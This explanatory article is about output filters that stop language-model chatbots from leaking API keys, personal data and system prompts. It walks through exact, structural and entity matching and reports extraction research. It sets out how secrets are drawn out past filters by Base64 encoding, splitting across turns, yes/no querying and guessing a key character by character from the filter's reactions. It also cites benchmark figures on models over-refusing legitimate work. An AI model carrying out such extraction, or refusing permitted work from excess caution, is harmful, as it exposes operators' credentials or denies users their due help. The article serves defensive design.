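# Output filters that keep language models from leaking secrets: how encoded and divided secrets get past them, and how entity recognition and structural matching help

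## What does an output filter check, and what counts as a leak?

An output filter is software that checks a language model's reply before the user receives it and removes or withholds anything the user must not have. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate a continuation of the text they receive. Companies now connect them to customer databases, internal documents and paid online services, so the text they receive often includes passwords, customers' personal details, or API keys, which are strings that programs send to online services to prove they have permission to use them. A secret here is any value that the system must not reveal to the person using it. Most output filters search one message at a time for a particular string, format or kind of name, so they may miss a secret that the model has encoded or divided over several replies.

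Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested 1,200 public applications on six commercial platforms and got more than 80% of them to disclose the hidden instructions their developers had written (*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, 2026). One popular travel-planning application's instructions included a key that let the model request routes from Amap, a Chinese map service. The application disclosed the key along with the rest of its instructions, and anyone who had it could have used Amap on the developer's account.

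### The path of one reply

Tern, an invented parcel company, has a chatbot on its website. Tern's developers wrote a system prompt, which is text that the operator places before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. It contains the refund rules, an instruction to be polite, and the key to Tern's tracking service (tern_Q7mVx2LcR9tZk4HwB8sNf3Yd). When a customer, Ines Okafor, asks where her parcel is, the application retrieves the order record, which contains her address, the tracking number, and the name and home telephone number of the sender, Tomasz Wieland.

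The application now joins the system prompt, the record, the earlier turns of the session, and the new question into one text. (A turn is one user message and the reply to it; a session is a series of turns that share one history.) The model generates a reply, which goes to the output filter. The filter may be a few lines of code in Tern's own application or a separate service. It can pass the reply unchanged, redact it by blanking out the telephone number, or block it. Nothing appears on Ines Okafor's screen until the filter has finished.

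Her own address may appear there. Mr Wieland's number may not, and the key may not appear on any customer's screen.

### Why the check sits outside the model

The simplest protection would be a line in the system prompt telling the model to keep the key secret, but the model receives that line and the key in the same form. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that a language model has no internal division between data and instructions, and only ever predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). To answer a question about a parcel, the model has to copy details from its input into its reply, and the key is as available for copying as the tracking number. The instruction makes the model less likely to copy the key, but the key is still in the input.

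In the survey by Yang and colleagues, about 52% of the developers whose applications leaked had included such an instruction. This shows that the instructions are far from enough, but judging whether they help at all would require the same figure for applications that did not leak.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three invented secrets into a system prompt and had a second language model try to extract them, with ten attempts a round for up to 500 rounds, each round building on what had worked before. Screening the user's messages for known attack patterns failed first, at round 39. Rules in the prompt against revealing credentials held until round 49, when the attacker obtained a near-complete leak. Security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt held until round 277, the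 longest of any defence that depended on the model. An output filter that blocked any reply containing strings from the system prompt let no secrets through in any run.

An attacker may persuade the model to print the key, but the filter then compares the printed text with a stored string, and the result depends only on that text. An output filter also has less to cover than an input filter, because there are unlimited ways to ask for a secret, while the developer has a short list of the secrets. The filter's resistance to persuasion comes as much from its fixed rule as from its position after the model. If the filter is itself a language model, wording in the reply can sway it too, and Deep and colleagues warn that any such filter must stay out of the user's reach.

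Their result should be treated with some caution. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and their stress-test total of 15,000 attacks does not match their description of six runs of 5,000. The scoring is a bigger problem. The program that decided whether a secret had leaked searched for it as a literal string, much as the filter did, so a reply containing the key in an encoded form would have passed the filter and been scored as no leak. They acknowledge this limitation in the paper. The experiment does show that no secret got out word for word, which is still much better than any of the other defences achieved alone.

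A more cautious model probably can't replace an output filter, because it would also refuse too much legitimate work. *CredLeakBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), measured how often they send credentials to a destination with no right to them. Every model leaked. When the agents worked without an explicit request to log in, they leaked less but refused far more legitimate work. For Anthropic's Opus 4.8, leakage fell from 31.2% to 1.8% while false refusals rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. Sending a password to a fraudulent site is a different failure from printing one in a chat, but relying on the model's own caution is likely to involve a similar trade-off in both cases. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, published by OWASP, a non-profit that gives security advice to software developers, recommends inspecting the output with an independent system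 rather than relying on instructions in the prompt. It also advises developers to keep credentials out of the prompt.

An output filter guards only the model's replies. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how a key that enters a conversation also ends up in stored histories, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages, any of which can disclose it later. Some well-known exposures never involved a model's reply. Deep and colleagues' list of real-world prompt leaks includes the 1.5 million API tokens exposed in early 2026 at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Wiz, a security company that found the flaw, reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that the cause was a misconfigured database that anyone could query.

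### Three states of knowledge, three detectors

What a filter can look for depends on what its developers know about the secret beforehand.

Tern's developers put the tracking key into the system prompt themselves, so they can give the filter the same string. The filter then searches each reply for it, a method called exact matching. The key's 24 random letters and digits will practically never appear in a reply by chance, so an alarm almost always means a real leak. But exact matching fails if the key appears in the reply in an altered form.

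A filter may also need to catch a secret that nobody has registered with it or perhaps even remembers, such as another company's API key that a member of staff once pasted into the notes on an order. Many services issue keys in a fixed format. Tern's keys, for example, start with "tern_" followed by 24 characters. Structural matching recognises a secret by its prefix, length and character set, by a checksum (characters computed from the others, as on a bank card), or by how random it looks. This catches keys that the developers have never seen, as long as they know the format. Kenney and colleagues, who used prefix patterns to search for stray credentials in their own experiments, name unknown formats as a limitation. The method also raises false alarms, because order numbers and file identifiers can look as random as keys.

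Mr Wieland's name has no distinctive format, so the developers can specify in advance only that replies should not contain strangers' names. To enforce this, the filter needs named-entity recognition (NER), in which a trained model labels stretches of text as persons, places, organisations and so on, largely from the surrounding words. The model will sometimes mislabel ambiguous names such as "Rose Lane", which may be a street or a woman. Even a correctly labelled name may not be a leak, because it may belong to the user, as when Ines Okafor is told "The driver will ask for Ines Okafor".

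These categories describe what the defender knows about a secret, and the same secret can move from one to another. For example, Tern's application has just retrieved the record containing Mr Wieland's name and number. If it passes both to the filter along with the reply, the filter can search for those exact values without first having to classify "Wieland" as a surname. The harder methods are for values that the application cannot list.

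### How much of a secret is a leak?

The plainest leak is a reply that contains the secret in full. A reply also leaks the secret if it contains any reversible transformation of it, however different it looks, because the reader can recover the original exactly. Examples include writing the secret in Base64 (a standard way of rewriting data in 64 plain characters), writing it backwards, and adding a space after every character.

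Revealing part of a secret is a serious leak when the remainder is small enough to guess, or when it may follow in a later turn. Each of the 24 random characters in Tern's key can take 62 values, so there are 62²⁴, or about 10⁴³, possible keys. If a reply reveals the first twelve of those characters, some 3 × 10²¹ candidates remain, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 100 million years, so half the key is useless on its own. If a reply reveals the last four digits of a six-digit access code, only 100 candidates remain, and anyone can try those in an afternoon unless the system limits attempts. A fragment (a part too small or too altered to match the filter's rule alone) matters chiefly because the rest may follow later. The prefix "tern_" reveals only what every customer with a key already has.

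A reply can also leak without containing any of the secret's characters, so no string search will find the leak. A truthful answer to a yes-or-no question about the value can halve the number of candidates, so twenty well-chosen answers can identify a six-digit code, and about 143 would identify Tern's key. Deep and colleagues saw their attacker collect this kind of information from how the model's refusals changed with the question.

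Published leak rates depend heavily on what researchers count as a leak. Deep and colleagues scored each reply from 0 to 1, adding 0.30 for each secret found, 0.10 for the chatbot's name and 0.05 for each run of seven or more consecutive words from the system prompt. They called any score above zero a leak, so a reply that gave only the chatbot's name would count. Yang and colleagues could not see the real prompts, so unless a developer confirmed the text, they required consistent content in at least seven of ten repetitions and the agreement of two reviewers. Their 80% leak rate measures leaked instructions, not leaked credentials, and only 1.6% of the leaking applications, about 17 out of 1,064, exposed access secrets such as keys.

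### Accident, extraction and hostile text

Secrets get into replies by several routes, and the route affects the form they take. Some leaks are accidental. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and Liu (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities, and found 1,708 security issues in 520 of them. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities. A programmer prints a credential while testing, the agent software feeds everything printed into the model's input, and the model may then repeat it. Because nobody is trying to hide the credential, it will usually appear in its ordinary form, which a filter has the best chance of catching.

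A user who wants the secret can ask for it in any form the filter is likely to miss and try again after each failure. Most research on prompt leaks studies this case, which is also why encoding and dividing secrets matter.

In the remaining case, the user is innocent and the hostile text is in something the model reads for the user, such as a web page, an email or a retrieved document. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. SecurityWeek reported in April 2026 that researchers had used comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to make AI coding agents reveal credentials, in one case through a log. The secret may then reach someone other than the user, and a filter that checks only the chat window can miss the leak.

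### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is harmless text that the filter flags, and a false negative is a real leak that it misses. Recall is the share of real leaks that the filter catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are real leaks. People often quote recall when a buyer would want precision, and the two can differ greatly when leaks are rare.

Suppose that 1 reply in 10,000 holds a secret, and that a filter has 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it flags one harmless reply in a hundred. Over a million replies the counts are these:

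| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Reply holds a secret (100) | 99 | 1 |
| Reply is harmless (999,900) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

There are 10,098 alarms and 99 of them are real, a precision of just under 1%. In general, if *p* is the share of replies that hold a secret, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}.$$

Better recall hardly helps. At 100% recall, the filter would raise one more true alarm and the same 9,999 false ones. To make even half the alarms real, Tern would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 1 in 10,000. Exact matching on a long random key easily achieves that, but a recogniser of personal names is unlikely to. This is a good reason to blank out a suspected name and block the whole reply only for a confirmed key.

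Precision also depends on how many of the replies being checked contain secrets, not just on the filter. In sessions that already look like attacks, where perhaps 1 reply in 10 contains a secret, about 92% of the same filter's alarms would be correct.

Recall can also mislead, because a figure of 99% is an average over the leaks in a test set. It describes accidental leaks fairly well if the test set resembles them, but a user trying to extract the key does not sample from that set at random. A fixed rule always returns the same verdict on the same text, so once that user finds an altered form of the key that passes, it will pass every time, and recall for that form is zero.

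## Why does an encoded or divided secret pass a filter that reads one message at a time?

A filter's rule checks the text of one reply and returns either a match or no match. Tern's developers want to stop customers from learning the tracking key, but in code they can only write a condition on characters, such as "the reply contains tern_Q7mVx2LcR9tZk4HwB8sNf3Yd". Usually a customer who learns the key has received exactly those characters in that order. If the model encodes the key or divides it over several replies, the customer can still learn it, but the filter finds no match because no single reply contains that string.

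### One key in three forms

Suppose Tern's filter searches each reply for the full key (the exact rule) and for any string in Tern's key format (the structural rule).

| Text in the reply | Exact rule | Structural rule | What the reader ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| tern_Q7mVx2LcR9tZk4HwB8sNf3Yd | match | match | nothing, because the filter blocks the reply |
| dGVybl9RN21WeDJMY1I5dFprNEh3QjhzTmYzWWQ= | no match | no match | the whole key, after one decoding step |
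| tern_Q7mVx2LcR9tZ | no match | no match | half the key |
| k4HwB8sNf3Yd (in the next reply) | no match | no match | the whole key |

The second row is the key in Base64. Base64 takes the characters three at a time, writes each group as 24 bits, splits those into four blocks of six, and replaces each block with one of 64 characters, so "ter" becomes "dGVy". In a case-sensitive comparison, the encoded key shares no two consecutive characters with the original.

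In the last two rows, the filter checks each reply, finds no match and keeps no record of it. The customer only has to join the two halves in order. The filter never tests the joined string, because no single reply contains it.

Neither rule has a bug. The developers can and probably should add a rule for Base64, but there are unlimited reversible ways to rewrite a string.

### Transforming, spreading and combining

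When the model transforms a secret, one reply contains all of it, but the filter doesn't know how to undo the transformation. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) prove in *Position* that no filter can fully solve this problem. They assume that the filter must block certain content however the model expresses it, and that a user can have the model apply any reversible transformation while the filter has no information about which one. For any permitted reply and any forbidden text, some reversible transformation turns the text into the reply, so the reply could be the forbidden text in disguise. To block every disguise, the filter would have to block everything, and the only consistent alternative is to permit everything.

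The proof describes a worst case. Its transformation depends on both texts, whereas a real user does not know the key and has to choose a method that works on any key, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. Convenient methods, such as Base64, have public decoding procedures that a filter can also run. The proof also assumes that the model carries out the transformation without mistakes, which was doubtful for many models in 2023 but is much less so now, particularly for models that can run code.

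When the model spreads a secret over several turns, each piece may appear in its ordinary characters, so there is nothing to decode. The filter misses the secret because it can't see the earlier replies. It needs memory of those replies to catch a divided secret and decoding to catch a transformed one, so a user who combines division with encoding can defeat a filter that has only one of these defenses.

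Some leaks contain no piece of the secret. Suppose Tern does not tell recipients who sent an anonymous gift. Through separate questions, a recipient learns that the parcel came in at one village's depot, that a business account paid for it, and that the account belongs to a clock repairer. If the village has only one clock repairer, she can find out his name. Even if a filter joined the three replies into one text, it would find no name, and it would need information about the village's trades to detect the leak.

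Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, tested this kind of combination on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. Their filter was Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and they picked questions it had flagged. A language model playing the attacker split each question into innocent-looking subquestions, put them to a larger model behind the filter, and used the answers to choose an option. For comparison, the attacker also used PAIR, which keeps rewording the forbidden question until it gets through.

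With a small Llama model as the attacker, splitting gained about twice as much information on the biology questions (0.59 against 0.28 on the researchers' scale). It also set off the filter less often, with 0.03 flags per attack against 0.13 (an attack typically took six exchanges). The pattern was the same with a second attacker model, although the advantage on chemistry was not statistically significant. The questions tested general knowledge, and the attacker could already guess fairly well, so the size of the gain may not carry over to stored secrets. But splitting should rarely set off any filter that judges each answer separately.

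### How much can one reply carry?

A secret drawn at random from *K* equally likely values holds log₂ *K* bits of information. For six characters, each chosen from the 62 letters and digits,

$$\log_2 62^6 = 6 \times \log_2 62 \approx 35.7 \text{ bits}.$$

If a reply can take *k* forms that the reader can tell apart, it carries at most log₂ *k* bits. Dividing one number by the other gives the smallest number of replies that could reveal the secret with certainty:

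| Possible replies | Most bits per reply | Replies for a six-character secret | Replies for Tern's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes or no | 1 | 36 | 143 |
| yes, no or a refusal | 1.58 | 23 | 91 |
| one letter or digit | 5.95 | 6 | 24 |

The second row is included because a refusal can also reveal information about the secret. If the model refuses more often when the true answer is yes, each refusal is evidence for yes. A refusal reveals nothing only if it is equally likely whatever the secret is. In *Position*, Glukhov and colleagues point out that even a filter that permits just two different replies can leak a secret one bit at a time, so only a filter that always returns the same reply leaks nothing.

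These are the best figures a user could hope for, and they require truthful answers and questions that divide the remaining candidates evenly. Models make mistakes and sometimes refuse for unrelated reasons, so a real reply usually carries less. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, give a lower bound that allows for this. Let *I* be the average number of bits about the secret that one reply reveals, and ε the chance of a wrong result that the user will accept. The number of queries *N* must then satisfy

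$$N \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}.$$

With a six-character secret and ε = 0.01, the user needs at least 35 queries if each reply reveals one bit, and at least 344 if each reveals a tenth of a bit.

(Kaneko and Baldwin also give a shorter bound, log₂(1/ε)/*I*, which they present as holding for any kind of target. It can't hold for all of them. One reliable answer settles a yes-or-no question with no error, while the formula would demand more and more answers as ε shrinks.)

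Their experiments support the inverse relation between leakage and effort. In attacks on seven models, including attempts to extract system prompts, an attacker who adapted each query to the earlier replies needed about a thousand queries when only the model's answers were visible. Showing the model's numerical scores for possible next tokens cut this to about a hundred, and showing its full reasoning cut it to a few dozen. For system prompts, they counted an attack as successful once the extracted text was at least 80% similar to the original on a standard measure of overlap, so the figures don't measure how many queries an exact key would take. Because visible reasoning made attacks so much faster, an application that displays it should probably filter it too.

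By the same arithmetic, twenty yes-or-no answers about a six-character secret leave about 54,000 of the original 57 billion candidates. A limit of twenty turns is still a reasonable defence if the system also limits wrong guesses, but it is not much use if the customer can open a new session and carry on.

### The argument from composition

Why can't a better rule solve the problem of divided secrets? Glukhov and colleagues offer a general argument in *Position*, which the same five authors had first published in *LLM Censorship* (2023). It has four premises:

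1. A forbidden whole consists of parts and a way of putting them together.
2. Each part is permissible by itself.
3. The user can obtain the parts separately and knows how to assemble them.
4. The filter judges each reply by itself.

The filter therefore passes every part, and the user assembles the whole. The authors give the example of a malicious program built from functions that each have ordinary uses. They argue that the parts are permissible because any text eventually breaks down into letters, and a model that isn't allowed to print letters is useless.

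The fourth premise does not hold for a stateful filter, which keeps earlier replies and checks them together with the new one. If it joins the two halves of Tern's key, the exact rule matches. Glukhov and colleagues anticipate this defense and reply that the user can collect the parts in separate conversations, under separate accounts or from different public models, so that no single memory contains them all. This reply is strong for a malicious program but weaker for Tern's key, because only Tern's own system has the key and another company's model could not supply the second half. The filter's memory would have to cover all of Tern's sessions and accounts, which is difficult but limited in scope.

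Some evidence suggests that memory helps. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark for testing attacks on AI agents. The attacker succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defending model met each attempt in a fresh session, and in 17 of 54 when the defending model could see the earlier attempts. The result is encouraging but limited, because the memory belonged to the model rather than to a filter, and the test covered only three scenarios and one attacking model.

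The second premise is also weaker for keys than for programs. The letter Q is harmless by itself, but the statement "the first character after the prefix is Q" reveals nearly six bits of Tern's key. Glukhov and colleagues observe that letters don't help someone who would already need to know the whole string to arrange them. Someone assembling a key doesn't need to know it beforehand, because the characters go from left to right and contain all the information.

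In principle, then, a filter could stop treating the parts as permissible by measuring how much each reply reveals instead of which characters it contains. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* develops this idea. If each reply may leak at most ε, then *k* replies leak at most *k*ε, plus a term for how far the replies depend on one another. To stay within the budget, the proposed filter sometimes withholds the model's reply at random and returns an empty one. Suppose Tern tolerates a leak of five bits over 100 replies, or 0.05 bits each, and the worst possible reply would reveal one bit. The filter could then pass only one reply in twenty, and the chatbot would lose 95% of its usefulness wherever the filter applied. Nobody would run a help desk this way, so the proposal is more valuable as a measure of how much usefulness a chatbot would lose in exchange for a real guarantee.

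### When the filter confirms a guess

A filter can also leak a secret by blocking a reply. Suppose Tern's filter blocks only the exact key, and a customer has the model repeat a guess at it. The reply disappears only if the guess is right, so the customer can tell whether they have found the key.

This hardly matters for a key as long as Tern's, but it does for a six-digit access code, because guesses made through the chatbot do not count towards the lock's limit on wrong attempts.

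A filter that reacts to parts of a key reveals much more. If it blocks any six consecutive characters of Tern's key, a customer who knows the five-character prefix "tern_" can find the next character in at most 62 guesses, then use the same method for each character after that. Finding all 24 unknown characters takes at most 24 × 62 = 1,488 guesses. A rule that catches more altered and partial forms can reveal more through its reactions, which is a drawback of the near-match searches in the next section.

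Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this on a larger scale in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*. They studied a filter that stops a model from reproducing its training data, like the one in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot. They gave GPT-Neo, a family of open language models, a filter that blocked any 20-token sequence from a stored collection, and added 1,000 private keys, each 512 characters long, to that collection. They could test a guess one token at a time by encouraging the model to produce a particular continuation and observing whether it appeared. They recovered about 90% of the keys, with around 340,000 queries on average. The models had never been trained on the keys, so the researchers learned them entirely from the filter.

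Their attack needed a great many queries and a filter that matched short sequences, and a query limit would make it much slower. The principle still holds for small secrets and partial-match rules.

The same work shows a risk of giving a filter a longer memory. Some security filters pool the history of all users so that an attacker can't escape detection by opening several accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues tested one that rejects any query resembling an earlier one. They could tell whether another user had sent a query by submitting it themselves and seeing whether the filter rejected it, with no errors on a test set of 2,000 images. A filter that checks each account separately misses a secret divided over two accounts, but pooling the accounts may reveal one customer's queries to another. The researchers suggest that a randomly chosen threshold might reduce the leak, but they did not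 test this.

A simpler precaution is for the filter to react the same way to right and wrong guesses. Tern's structural rule blocks any string of the form "tern_" plus 24 characters, so a customer whose guess of that form is blocked cannot tell whether it was the real key. Decoy secrets work similarly, since the filter blocks them along with the real one.

An attacker can learn even from ordinary refusals. Jain and colleagues gave an attacking model up to 15 attempts in each contest. It succeeded in 13 of 36 contests when it could see its earlier attempts and the responses to them, and in none when it could not. Across all 945 contests, no more than 1% of attacks on any defending model succeeded on the first attempt, but between 7.9% and 16.8% had succeeded after 15 attempts, depending on the model.

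### The 2024 SaTML competition

Debenedetti also helped organise a competition that tested output filters against people trying to get past them. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the event, held at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The organisers put a random six-character secret into the system prompt of either GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 70B. Each defending team could protect it with extra instructions in the prompt, a filter written in Python, and a second filter made of instructions to a language model. Other teams then tried to extract the secret. They could practise without limit on versions with different secrets, but had only ten guesses at the real one.

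Teams submitted 72 defences, and the organisers accepted the 44 that left the chatbot useful for ordinary questions. The attackers held 137,063 chats, of which 5,461 (4%) succeeded, and no defence stopped every team.

About 10% of chats with four or more user messages succeeded, compared with about 3% of those with a single message. Chats with four or more messages made up 15% of the successful chats and about 6% of the unsuccessful ones. Some of this difference may be due to attackers persisting when a chat was already going well. Dividing the attack over turns was often unnecessary, since 68% of the successful chats had only one user message. These figures don't capture attacks divided across chats, because if a team collected the secret over several chats, only the last was counted as a success. The organisers found such cases to be rare.

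The filters of the three winning defences were more thorough than a plain string search. Team Hestia's Python filter moved a window along the reply and removed anything that matched the secret, even if the capitalisation differed or one character was missing. It then put the whole reply into capitals, and a language model restored normal capitalisation. A six-character secret with five letters has 32 possible capitalisations, so an attacker who obtained the letters in order still had a good chance of running out of guesses. Team RSLLM also scrambled the capitalisation, and removed secrets that the model had spelled out letter by letter. Team WreckTheLine's filter searched for the secret in plain form, Base64 and two other standard encodings. All three teams put decoys in the prompt.

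Attackers got past these filters by having the model write the secret in forms the defenders had not anticipated, often after working out from earlier replies what the filter did. Some teams also used the filter to check a candidate secret without using one of their ten guesses, because certain defences responded differently when a reply contained the true secret.

Six of the seven most successful defences used Llama 2, although GPT-3.5 followed the defenders' instructions more reliably. Team Hestia's explanation was that attackers had more trouble getting GPT-3.5 to reveal the secret, but when they succeeded, it could carry out more complicated encodings. Llama 2 revealed the secret more easily, but usually with slight changes that a filter could catch. If this is right, transformed secrets have probably become a bigger problem since 2024, because models have become much better at following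 complicated instructions.

The competition's numbers are now mostly of historical interest, because both models are obsolete and a six-character secret is far easier to describe piece by piece than a modern API key. The rules also limited each filter to 512 characters, which is a few lines of code. The Python filter received the chat history, so a team could have written one that checked several turns together, but the limit left little room for that alongside everything else. Afterwards, WreckTheLine suggested that future filters look for separate segments of the secret, within one turn or over several. Defenders also could not update their filters during the attack phase, so an attacker could keep trying until something worked, whereas a company that monitors its logs can respond to repeated attempts.

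Models still leak secrets readily when no filter is present. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, placed a 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models, with instructions to protect it, and had an AI agent supervised by a human try to extract it. The attack succeeded on 296 of the models. They counted only replies that contained the code word for word, so encoded and partial leaks would add to the total, and a plain string search would have blocked every reply they counted. More than half of the successful attacks involved a language other than English, most often French, but a random code is the same in any language. They did not test what the agent would have tried next if a filter had blocked those replies.

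## How well does exact matching protect a secret whose value is known?

The plain string search that would have blocked those replies is older than chatbots. Build services, which compile and test programs automatically, log everything they print, and a careless command can print a password into the log. The services therefore search the log for a list of registered secrets and replace every match with asterisks. CircleCI's *Introduction to environment variables* presents this masking as a way to catch accidents and warns that any program that reformats the output could undo it. GitLab calls its version "best-effort". GitHub has also added a redaction step to its workflows for AI agents, where leaks are harder to catch because an outsider may be steering the model that writes the text.

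### From a registered value to a blocked reply

GitHub's *Secure use*, a security guide for its build service, advises against registering a block of structured data as one secret, because a log that contained only the password from that block would not match. Tern's developers should likewise register the key itself with the filter, not the paragraph of the system prompt that contains it. GitHub also tells developers to register anything made from a secret, such as a signed token or a Base64 copy.

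Ordinary software can alter a secret without anyone intending it. CloudBees' *Mask ephemeral secrets in Pipeline build logs* gives the example of a command shell that adds escape characters to a password containing quotation marks or brackets. Similarly, many chatbots format their replies in Markdown, where underscores can mark italics, so a model may put a backslash before the underscore in Tern's key. The filter checks the text with the backslash and finds no match, then the customer's browser removes the backslash and displays the correct key.

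If the filter runs as a separate service, the developers may not want a second copy of the key there. They can instead store a keyed hash, a short code computed from the tracking key and a separate hashing password. The filter computes the same kind of code for each stretch of the reply and checks for a match. The hashing password matters most when the filter stores codes for short pieces of the secret. Without it, a thief who copied the list of codes could try all 62⁸ (about 2 × 10¹⁴) possible eight-character pieces in about six hours at ten billion tries a second, then extend a recovered piece one character at a time. If the password is stored elsewhere, the thief can't test guesses against the copied list. Someone who takes over the running filter gets both the list and the password, and can run the same search.

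Changing one character of a text changes its hash completely, so a filter that stores only hashes can't detect near matches. Companies had this problem when they checked outgoing email and files against hashed fingerprints of confidential documents. In *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting*, Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai (2013) report that minor rewording defeated existing methods, and that fingerprints of whole documents caused false alarms because the documents also contained non-confidential passages. A later survey, *A Holistic View on Data Protection for Sharing, Communicating, and Computing Environments* (2022), lists the same weakness in a system that hashed short overlapping pieces of text.

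### Near matching

A filter that holds the key itself can compare more loosely. It can lowercase both the reply and the key and delete spaces, hyphens, backslashes and other separators, so that a key printed with a space after every character still matches. It can then slide a window the length of the key along the reply and allow one position to differ, which catches a key with a single altered character. A missing character shifts everything after it, so the filter also has to compare shorter windows with each version of the key that lacks one character. Team Hestia's filter in the SaTML competition did this for a six-character secret.

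For a long key, matching pieces is simpler and catches more. Tern's key has 24 random characters after its prefix, which contain 17 overlapping pieces of eight characters. Suppose the filter blocks any reply containing one of those pieces, and the model changes two of the 24 characters. The other 22 form at most three runs. Three runs of seven would hold only 21 characters, so at least one run has eight or more, and the filter finds a match wherever the two changes are. It also blocks a reply that contains only the first half of the key.

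Three changes, one at every eighth character, are enough to get past the filter. A model will rarely make them by accident, but a user who has worked out the rule can ask for them and then undo them.

### How short can the pieces be?

Shorter pieces catch more partial leaks and cause more false alarms. The number of false alarms is easy to estimate for random text. Take a reply of 2,000 characters, each equally likely to be any of the 62 letters and digits. A given piece of *k* characters has a chance of 1/62ᵏ of appearing at any one position, so the expected number of accidental matches is about 2000/62ᵏ. A secret of 40 characters has 41 − *k* overlapping pieces, and the expected number of matches for the whole secret is

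$$(41-k)\times\frac{2000}{62^k}.$$

| Length of piece | Expected matches, one piece | Expected matches, all pieces | Replies falsely flagged, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 20 | practically all |
| 3 | 0.0084 | 0.32 | about 270,000 |
| 4 | 0.00014 | 0.0050 | about 5,000 |
| 5 | 0.0000022 | 0.000079 | about 80 |
| 6 | 0.000000035 | 0.0000012 | about 1 |

If 100 replies in a million contain a real secret, as in the earlier example, four-character pieces produce fifty false alarms for every real leak. With six-character pieces, nearly every alarm is real. Looser matching needs longer pieces. When the filter ignores case, only 36 symbols remain, and six-character pieces cause about 32 false alarms per million instead of one. A seventh character brings the figure back to about one. If the filter ignored case and also accepted an altered character inside each six-character piece,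 false alarms would rise from 32 to about 6,800 per million. This would add little protection, because matching whole pieces already catches most small changes.

Real replies are in English or another natural language, where some strings are far more common than others. A piece such as "x2L" will almost never occur in a sentence about parcels, but "the" occurs around twenty times in 2,000 characters of English, compared with the 0.0084 in the table. Averaged over all possible random keys, English text produces no more false matches than random text, because a random piece is equally likely to be any string. But Tern has only one key, and if that key happened to contain a common string, it would set off the filter in almost every reply. If a hundred three-letter combinations are common enough to appear in most replies, about 8% of random 40-character keys contain at least one of them, ignoring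 case.

Passwords that people choose are much more likely to cause false matches, because they are often made of words. Build services have this problem even though they match only whole values. CircleCI's *Why are words being masked with asterisks in the build log* explains that a stored value such as "circleci" gets masked although it is hardly sensitive. CircleCI exempts the words "true" and "false" and values of fewer than four characters. An older version of GitLab's manual gives a stricter minimum of eight characters for any masked value.

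For a long random key, pieces of six to eight characters are worth matching, and eight is safer if the filter ignores case. The pieces should come only from the random part, because a piece that includes the known prefix "tern_" gives a customer a starting point for guessing the key one character at a time from the filter's reactions. Without the prefix, the customer would first have to guess eight random characters correctly, and even a 2,000-character reply packed with guesses would do so only about once in six billion tries. If the model has already disclosed seven characters in a row, however, the eighth takes at most 62 guesses. With eight-character pieces, the model can still print seven consecutive characters in any reply, so four replies could carry all 24.

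Matching pieces of a short PIN causes too many false alarms. Suppose that a typical Tern reply, with its tracking number, date and telephone number, has 30 places where four digits appear in a row. A given four-digit PIN will then turn up by chance in about 3,000 replies per million, and its two-digit pieces will match about once per reply. Looking only for the whole PIN as a separate number works better. If each reply contains two separate four-digit numbers, this gives about 200 false alarms per million replies, though far more if the PIN is also the current year, such as 2026. Also matching numbers that differ from the PIN by one digit would multiply the false alarms by 37. The filter therefore has to let partial leaks of a PIN through, even though revealing two of the four digits leaves only 100 candidates.

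Even a strict filter that also blocks near copies of a PIN doesn't fully protect it from an observer who can run the same model. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) recovered 24 of 50 PINs by statistically analyzing about twenty unrelated lists of numbers produced by the model for each PIN, after discarding every list that contained the PIN or a near copy. Their method needs the model's weights and a close approximation of the prompt, so it does not threaten a chatbot whose model is private.

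### Nine defences against a persistent attacker

The most direct test of exact matching is an April 2026 experiment by Deep and colleagues, in which one language model tried to extract three secrets from another. They compared nine configurations and called a leak critical if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which in practice meant that one reply revealed all three secrets.

| Configuration | Round of the first critical leak |
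|---|---|
| No defence | 9 |
| Screening of the user's messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| User's text marked off with tags | 84 |
| System prompt ranked above the user's text | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | none in 500 |
| All defences together | none in 500 |
| All defences except the output filter | none (worst score 0.10 in 5,000 attacks) |

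Gemini 2.5 Pro played both attacker and defender, with its safety filters off. After each round, the attacker reworked the five highest-scoring messages, wrote others in response to how the defender had refused, and drew the rest from more than 40 strategies. Scores stayed near zero for many rounds, then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round.

A developer who stopped after a few dozen attacks would therefore have thought the secrets were safe. After 25 rounds, the configuration with rules at both ends had leaked in only one of 250 attacks and its score was 0.05, but by round 277 its score had reached 0.95.

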